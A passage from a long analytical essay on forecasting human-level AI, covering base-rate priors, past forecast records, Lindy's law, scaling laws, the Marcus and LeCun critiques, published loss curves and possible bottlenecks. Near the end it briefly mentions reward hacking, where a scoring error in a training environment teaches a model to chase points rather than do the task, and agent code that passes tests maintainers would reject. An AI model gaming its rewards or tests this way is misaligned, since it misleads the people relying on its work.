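Davidson rejected this result because in 1956 the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. The rule's estimate also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last, which it shouldn't. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts.

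To repair the rule, Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, based on how long ambitious technologies usually take to develop. The central choice was 1 in 300 per year. On that assumption, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, and the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is about 4%. The estimate rises if attempts are measured by researchers' working time or by computing power, both of which were growing quickly. Davidson's weighted average was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

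The drop from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364 is small, so decades without human-level AI are weak evidence that it is still far away, unless someone expected it to be easy. A very low estimate must rest on something else, such as direct evidence of how current systems fall short or a belief that the problem needs centuries of work.

A critic quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that nobody can say what a "first trial" at human-level AI would be, let alone give it a sensible probability. This is a fair objection to the starting figure, and it also applies to counting paradigms, because nobody can say exactly when a paradigm has been fully tried, and deep learning is still being tried. Davidson also deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come to human level, because he meant the 8% as a starting point for people who would then add that evidence.

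### Adding present evidence to a base rate

Bayes' theorem, which IBM used to choose between possible words, also shows how to add evidence about a particular paradigm to a base rate. Laplace's rule gives a paradigm a 1 in 6 chance of reaching human-level AI, as if 10 of 60 paradigms would succeed. If a certain sign appears in half of those 10 and in a tenth of the other 50, it is five times as likely in a paradigm that will succeed. Five paradigms of each kind show the sign, so a paradigm that shows it has an even chance of success.

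The calculation is shorter with odds. A chance of 1 in 6 means odds of 1 to 5, and multiplying by the ratio of 5 gives 5 to 5. Other starting points and ratios lead to very different conclusions:

| Base rate | Evidence twice as likely if the paradigm will succeed | Five times | Twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 1 in 6 | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 in 4 | 40% | 63% | 87% |

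Evidence justifies a ratio of 5 only if failing paradigms seldom show it. Enthusiasm among companies and investors doesn't qualify, since expert systems had plenty of it. Steady improvement with more computing power is better evidence, but statistical speech recognition improved that way too, and neural networks still overtook it.

The best evidence that deep learning will reach human-level AI is probably that one model can do many unrelated jobs. None of the four earlier paradigms produced such a system, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that another failing paradigm would. A paradigm on its way to human-level AI would almost have to produce one at some stage. If its chance of doing so is 5 in 6, it is five times as likely as a failing paradigm to produce such a system, a likelihood ratio of 5.

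That argument is only as strong as the four cases behind it. It also depends on choosing breadth as the test after noticing that language models are broad. A sceptic could choose a different feature, such as unexpected failures on tasks close to ones a model does well, and argue for a ratio below 1.

Counting the same evidence several times would be a worse mistake. Proofs of famous theorems, better scores on freelance projects and faster programming all come largely from the same improvement in the same few models. If each seemed to justify a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying the three would give 125 and turn a 1 in 6 chance into 96%. MYCIN's builders ran into this problem when overlapping symptoms made a diagnosis look more certain than it was.

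### What 95 old forecasts show

A forecaster can look at how well earlier forecasters did instead of counting paradigms. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database included 95 predictions that gave a time for human-level AI, 62 of them from experts, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

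The experts disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more. They favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did everyone else:

| Group | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |

A date about 20 years away is soon enough to make the subject seem important, but the forecaster's career may be over before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found less support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

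Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on human-level AI. They also distinguished "grind", which managers can schedule fairly well, from insight, which managers can't schedule. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis.

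The study gives good reason to distrust any single date, because the forecasts are so far apart that most must be wrong. It gives much less reason to think that human-level AI will come later than forecasters say. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala were struck by how closely the waiting times in those predictions resembled the waiting times in the rest. But only predictions with early dates could have failed by then, and similar waiting times don't show that the others will fail too. For example, someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away predicted a date between 2026 and 2035, and most of that range is still open.

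Reducing a forecast to one year also discards much of what the forecaster said. In 1977 John McCarthy guessed that the remaining work would take five to 500 years. Armstrong's method takes the middle of a range, so it would turn this admission of ignorance into a prediction for about 2229.

### How many independent opinions are there?

The collection of 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser suspected of being badly skewed grew out of MIRI's search. Three groups supplied most of it. The earliest AI scientists made only five of the forecasts. Another 18 came from futurists who had known one another since the 1990s, many through the same mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

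People who read the same mailing lists influence one another, so we learn much less from 18 of their forecasts than from 18 by strangers. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, but they all answered in the same short period, with the same recent events in mind. One person can also be mistaken for several independent forecasters. For example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would far surpass people by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

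The collection was often based on secondhand accounts, and Muehlhauser frequently found that such accounts differed from the originals. Muehlhauser also came across forecasts in ordinary reading that were missing from the collection. A search among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different results. Muehlhauser therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection, and that advice must also apply to the cluster around 20 years.

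### Forecasters since 2021

More recent forecasts are easier to judge because they had clear questions and short deadlines. Forecasters who misjudged how well language models would do on tests in 2021 and 2022 usually guessed too low.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted scores for June 2022. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported the results in 2023:

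| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH: problems from high-school competitions | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and the test's creators had written that larger models alone would not bring substantial gains. AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022 were also too cautious. They expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT could do so within months. But respondents to an earlier survey, from 2016, had been wrong in both directions. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language.

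The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related trends. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3%. Anyone who underestimated language models would have been wrong about all four questions, so the four errors weren't independent.

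The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

Forecasts about AI on the Metaculus site were more mixed. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from the site in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by mid-2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall lean towards optimism or pessimism. The forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in supercomputers and in the number of research papers. They did only a little better than chance. But some of these questions had little to do with AI's abilities, because many of the supercomputers ran scientific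 simulations and the count of papers could depend on conference deadlines.

By 2025 forecasters had become much better at predicting test scores. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people who had forecast that year's results at its start:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
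| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting figure for revenue was several months old, but a current one would not have made the forecast accurate. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, and many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. The underestimate is striking because these forecasters were among the people most likely to expect too much. Half of them thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

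Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for the organization that used to be called Open Philanthropy, thinks results like these should make outsiders trust the people who took advanced AI seriously early on. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalls dismissing talk of AI risk at a 2015 conference as a distraction from helping the poor, and now considers that a serious mistake. But Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculations turned out badly. A group can be early and bold and still be wrong, and people are more likely to remember the groups that were right.

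Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-term forecast to believe. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on short-term questions as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between accuracy on the early questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for ordinary work.

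The newer record shows that forecasts about AI are not always too optimistic. People with something to sell, such as the makers of driverless cars, promised too much in these years, but forecasters with no product often expected too little progress. Discounting both groups' predictions by the same amount would make some of the best recent forecasts less accurate.

### Would a missing paradigm take long to find?

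Many sceptics think that language models can't reach human-level AI and that researchers will need a new paradigm, which they assume is a long way off. Scott Alexander disputes that it is a long way off in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. The new paradigm would then be no bigger a change than deep learning, which he dates to 2010, or the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

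Alexander estimates the wait with a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. If a situation has lasted *s* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is:

*s* ÷ (*s* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance that nothing as important would appear in the next three years was 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 75%, leaving a 25% chance that something would.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance of another within | 50% | 75% |
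|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Many believers in language models think human-level AI will take about three to five years. Alexander concludes that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to put off worrying about human-level AI. This follows if the rule holds, but the same rule gives a 25% chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear before 2053.

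The rule is closely related to Laplace's. If each of the nine years since 2017 counts as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 23% chance of success within the next three years, and dividing the same period into shorter attempts brings the figure closer to 25%. Both rules therefore have the same weakness of ignoring everything except the length of the wait.

The physicist J. Richard Gott made the rule famous with an example from 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old. Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. He reasoned that an observer probably hasn't arrived at a special moment in a thing's life. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this reasoning does not justify the forecast. Half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but once we know the age of a particular thing, how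 much longer we should expect it to last depends on how long things of that kind last. Someone who walks into a two-hour film after 90 minutes should expect 30 more minutes, not another 90.

In another example from Caves, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series for 79 years as of 1996, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If they were as likely to win as any other team, the chance was 26%. They won in 2005. Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when nothing indicates how long the thing should last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which uses the rule to estimate how long alien technology might remain detectable, cites a defence of it by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that many different processes produce the pattern the rule describes, so it can be a useful guide when we know very little.

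We know a little more than that about AI paradigms. Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries has no entries between 1967 and 2010. In 2009 the rule would have given a 2% chance of a major advance within a year, and deep learning arrived the next year. One such miss doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how little the length of the gap revealed about when it would end. The list also omits backpropagation but includes a 2024 advance, training models to reason step by step. If that was as important as the transformer, the rule gives a 25% chance of another major advance within eight months.

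Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule suggests, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI systems will soon help them. Davidson's figures give this some support, since counting researchers' time instead of years doubled the central estimate from 4% to 8%. The easiest ideas may already have been found, but Alexander replies that growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for that in other fields.

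A bigger weakness in the argument is that finding a new paradigm is not the same as reaching human-level AI. The rule estimates when the next important idea will appear, but most important ideas in AI's history fell short of their widest goals. If a new paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 1 in 6 chance of being enough for human-level AI, the combined chance is about 4%. With even odds that it is enough, the combined chance is 12.5%. A new paradigm would also take time to develop. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander thinks a successor would take less time because companies have already built the computers. That holds only if the new method runs well on the same chips.

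Alexander applied the same rule to deep learning's current progress in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026. If the trend began in 2019, it had lasted seven years and had a 22% chance (2 ÷ 9) of ending within two more. If it began with the 2012 image contest, the chance was 12.5%. Alexander admits not knowing what the rule's assumptions mean for AI, and recommends it only to people who reject more detailed models.

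If language models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already have, and then progress at the old rate. Earlier delays were much longer. Researchers needed 24 years to get from Rosenblatt's list of unsolved problems to a widely known method for training hidden layers, and progress in speech recognition stalled for much of the 2000s, until deep networks arrived. Today's companies have far more money, more researchers and more half-tested ideas, so a delay of decades is less likely now. But to recover in months, they would have to be many times faster than their predecessors.

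## Whether deep learning is levelling off

Alexander's forecast of a quick recovery matters only if language models stop improving, and by December 2026 they had not. But the people who warned of a plateau were partly right, because OpenAI's own measurements show that one kind of improvement nearly stalled between 2023 and late 2025.

### How a scaling law works

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers call this stage pretraining and measure its success by the model's loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over all the predicted tokens in a long text. A model that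 gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

No model can reach 0, because the sentence could just as well have ended in "cheese". Researchers call the unavoidable part irreducible loss and the rest reducible loss. A scaling law relates the reducible part to the resources used in training. For computing power, a realistic version is:

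reducible loss = constant × (computing power)^(−0.05)

| Increase in computing power | Reducible loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

Ten times the computing power cuts reducible loss by about 11%. Halving reducible loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computing power, or slightly over a million times. The returns therefore diminish from the start, because each tenfold increase takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and removes a little less loss.

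Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made these laws famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Some of the trends they reported held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Companies could so estimate how much better a larger model would be before they paid for it, which Lenat could never do for Cyc. But the laws summarise past measurements, and no theory guarantees that the next tenfold increase will follow them.

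### Why lower loss need not mean a more useful model

Loss counts every token equally, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting commas and brackets that no user cares about. A small fall can also matter a great deal, because a drop of 0.14 in the average loss makes a typical correct line of 20 tokens about 16 times as probable.

Loss also doesn't reflect the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage begins. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had almost the same loss but very different abilities. The table adds figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The capability score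 is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Released | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, but its capability score was 12 points lower. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

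Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still considers loss the best single measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, disagrees about using loss to set limits on AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

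Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much each stage of training contributes. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose about 52% as fast as the overall capability of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a halt in pretraining progress would roughly halve the pace of improvement, but Ivanov doubts we can assume that they do.

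### Marcus and the wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case for a plateau in his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that predicting words is not comprehension, and that scaling laws might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He thought scaling might already be reaching its limits, because larger models were improving little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, and it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

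Marcus was right that scaling laws are not guaranteed to hold, but wrong to suspect that models were near their limits in reasoning. Later chatbots handled such stories easily, and the mathematics that models did in 2026 rules out a limit anywhere near GPT-3's level.

Marcus defended the essay in early 2025 in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He conceded that he had not anticipated how well OpenAI's research assistant would work, but said there had been only one more across-the-board leap, GPT-4, and that no system yet deserved the name GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it measured each jump on the tests that mattered at the time, so the two are hard to compare. GPT-5 looked like a small step partly because it came after o3, which scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

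Marcus also said that the new reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had improved mainly at coding and mathematics. Findings from Epoch AI supported this. Progress sped up on three measures around the time these models arrived, but not on a fourth, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their training on tasks like that. Marcus's claim is weaker now that the best agent completes two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which involve design or animation.

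His proposed remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic rules. He counts the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example because rules checked some of its answers during training. This is a weak example, since the network still produced the answers. The proof checkers used for this year's mathematical results are a better one, though neural networks still find the proofs.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. One piece of his evidence was that Grok 3 still made basic mistakes despite using 15 times the computing power of its predecessor. But under the scaling law above, 15 times the computing power cuts reducible loss by only 13%, so the result is hardly evidence against the law, though it does count against people who had promised a revolution from more chips.

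OpenAI's figures later gave Marcus better support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of the company's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Their progress in those years came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Marcus had therefore noticed a real slowdown in pretraining, but he was wrong about what would follow. Deep learning kept improving through post-training, and in 2026 pretraining began to improve again too.

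His financial forecast is harder to judge. In February 2025 he told readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon". By early April the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen by more than 20%, and Nvidia and other AI shares had fallen further. The main trigger was new American tariffs, whereas Marcus had expected price wars and unreliable models to cause the correction. Shares then recovered, and even after another sharp fall in autumn 2026 the index was about a fifth higher than on the day he wrote.

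### LeCun's case for other architectures

Yann LeCun, whose digit-reading networks helped start the field, thinks language models are the wrong kind of neural network. He left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, explains his design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA).

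A language model predicts the next piece of raw data. A JEPA system compresses its input into a summary that leaves out unimportant detail, then predicts the next summary. When a cup falls off a table, for example, it would predict that the cup will hit the floor and ignore the exact pattern of light on the handle. LeCun wants to pair this with a system that acts and learns from the results, so that the combined system can predict how its plans would turn out before carrying them out. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command.

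His best argument is that people learn from far less experience. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving, while Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because every car in its fleet shares what the software learns. But where examples are scarce or dangerous to collect, a method that needs fewer of them would have an advantage.

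LeCun's specific predictions about language models have done less well. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. His broader claim, that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling language models, has no deadline and remains open. It is also getting harder to test because companies no longer rely on scaling alone to improve their models.

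The evidence is mixed on whether language models already contain something like a model of the world. Researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. Another group trained networks to give almost flawless driving directions in New York, then found that the networks' internal maps included impossible streets.

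LeCun's alternative is also far from ready. Investors gave AMI Labs more than $1 billion, although it had no plans to earn revenue. The head of Odyssey, which builds similar systems, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, and some startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

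If LeCun succeeds, deep learning will continue, because his systems are neural networks too. His argument is about how long language models will last within the paradigm. Some of the leading companies are already looking for a replacement, although Astral Codex Ten argues that such companies won't risk pursuing one while scaling still works. Google DeepMind builds world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

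### Senator's three endings

Senator describes three ways today's boom could end:

- *Disillusionment* means that expectations prove unrealistic, funding dries up and researchers avoid the term "AI". This is what happened to expert systems.
- *Realism* means that excitement fades slowly while people learn what the technology is good for.
- *Explosion* means that the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

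The comparison with expert systems is based mainly on the behaviour of researchers and investors. The number of paper titles mentioning language models at AI's main American conference rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025, a much larger increase than expert systems ever caused. Senator also cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and notes that the release of GPT-5 had made people more sceptical about reaching AGI by scaling.

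Both observations date from 2025, and the second now looks weak because GPT-5's successors solved famous mathematical problems within about a year. Failed pilots are better evidence, but companies also wasted a great deal of money on early websites, so the failures don't show which of the three endings to expect. Senator deliberately leaves aside whether the models' technical faults will be fixed, so the comparison doesn't show whether deep learning has the kind of bottleneck that stopped expert systems.

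The internet is also a poor example of an ending separate from disillusionment, because it went through disillusionment too. Internet shares collapsed in 2000 and many companies closed, but the technology still transformed the world. Deep learning could likewise go through disillusionment, Senator's first ending, and still reach the third, transformation.

### OpenAI's faster fall in loss

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. For METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up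 of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

This is strong evidence against a plateau in pretraining, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation in place of dates. Without that graph, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company used computing power more efficiently or just used much more of it.

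As a rough estimate, if the scaling law applies here, going from o3's loss of 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 30 times the computing power if all of o3's loss were reducible, and about 1,800 times if only half were. The world's supply of new AI chips grew about fourfold in those 19 months. OpenAI could have devoted a larger share of its chips to one model, but better data and methods probably produced much of the improvement.

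Other evidence supports this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. American AI laws use that threshold to define the largest models. Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were much smaller, at 10¹⁹ calculations, so the proportions may differ for large models.

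OpenAI's data also has weaknesses. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for the change, some real progress in 2024 would not show up in the data. That might explain part of the flat stretch, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall two years later.

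On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more serious alternative in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. On this account, the steep fall happened because OpenAI was catching up, and it will not last.

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, help to test this. They use different data, so only the changes over time are comparable:

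| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026. The second figure overstates the recent speed-up, because the last model in the table is internal, and companies have internal models for some time before release. So Anthropic, which had not stalled as badly as OpenAI, sped up by a factor of about two at most. This fits gw's explanation quite well. METR also thinks Anthropic's acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat before.

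Capability indices show no sudden break in early 2026 either. METR researchers hypothesize that some models make better use of extra tokens while working on a problem, which could raise their test scores without affecting loss. The tests may also be part of the problem, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

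Progress in pretraining has probably resumed, and capability has probably risen throughout. The sevenfold figure describes one company in one year, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR also had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. If that is right, progress could reinforce itself, because better models would do more of the research that produces better models.

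Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They can check the public trend, which has another possible explanation. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

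Epoch AI's index supports the description of the first jump. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models gained about 12.6 points a year, rising from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025. METR's judgment should carry some weight because METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not. But the public data can't show whether the gain was one-time or self-reinforcing until there has been time for a second acceleration.

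### Cost and computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Cheaper access to abilities that models already had matters for adoption, but it doesn't show that the best models are getting better.

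Computing capacity is still growing, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew sixfold in 2023 and now grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew at 2.5-fold a year and nothing else improved, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years, and halving reducible loss would take 15 years. Fast progress would therefore require methods and data to keep improving, which is less predictable than buying chips.

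### Bottlenecks that could return

**Data.** IBM's speech researchers could find so little text that they had to rely on documents from antitrust cases. Today's developers have used much of the public web. Patel and Han's results suggest that choosing and preparing text well has so far made up for the shortage of new text, and developers also train on text written by models. The shortage of data is more pressing for robots and world models, because there is no equivalent of the web for data on handling objects.

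Shortages of power and building sites would slow the growth of computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In November, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and restrictions won nearly everywhere. Even if capacity grew more slowly, researchers could still find more efficient methods, though they also need computing power for their experiments.

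**Reliability.** Many earlier systems looked better in demonstrations than they really were, and language models can look better than they are on tests. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that when recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a standard automated test, software maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Models have improved since, but R1 had the same gap between passing a test and doing acceptable work when it was used in DEC's factories.

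**Tasks without clear measures of success** seem the most likely bottleneck, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the answer. Unlike expert systems, it does not need specialists to state their rules, but somebody still has to specify what counts as a good result, which is easy for a proof but hard for a business plan. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and according to 机器之心, a scoring mistake in even one of them can teach a model to chase points rather than do the task. The experts consulted for the expert system R1 had trouble listing rules but could recognise a mistake when they saw one, so human or AI judges may be able to mark work even when nobody can define what makes it good. However, the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was not yet good enough.

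### A financial bust is not a technical plateau

Finance could limit deep learning even if none of these bottlenecks does. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November.

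None of those worries was that models had stopped improving. A bust differs from a plateau, where companies can double their spending and get little for it. In a bust, companies have less to spend, but each dollar still buys better results than it did the year before. Speech recognition, for example, kept improving through the AI winter of the late 1980s.

A long bust could still make progress appear to level off. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. How much a bust slowed progress would depend on how much of the recent improvement came from ideas that a poorer company could also have had.

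Companies may also slow down on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can monitor their models well enough. If they did, a flat loss curve would no longer be evidence of a technical limit. Kaplan adds that making its loss look worse than it is would cost a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss.

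### Where the forecasts diverge

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different things:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
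| Ege Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

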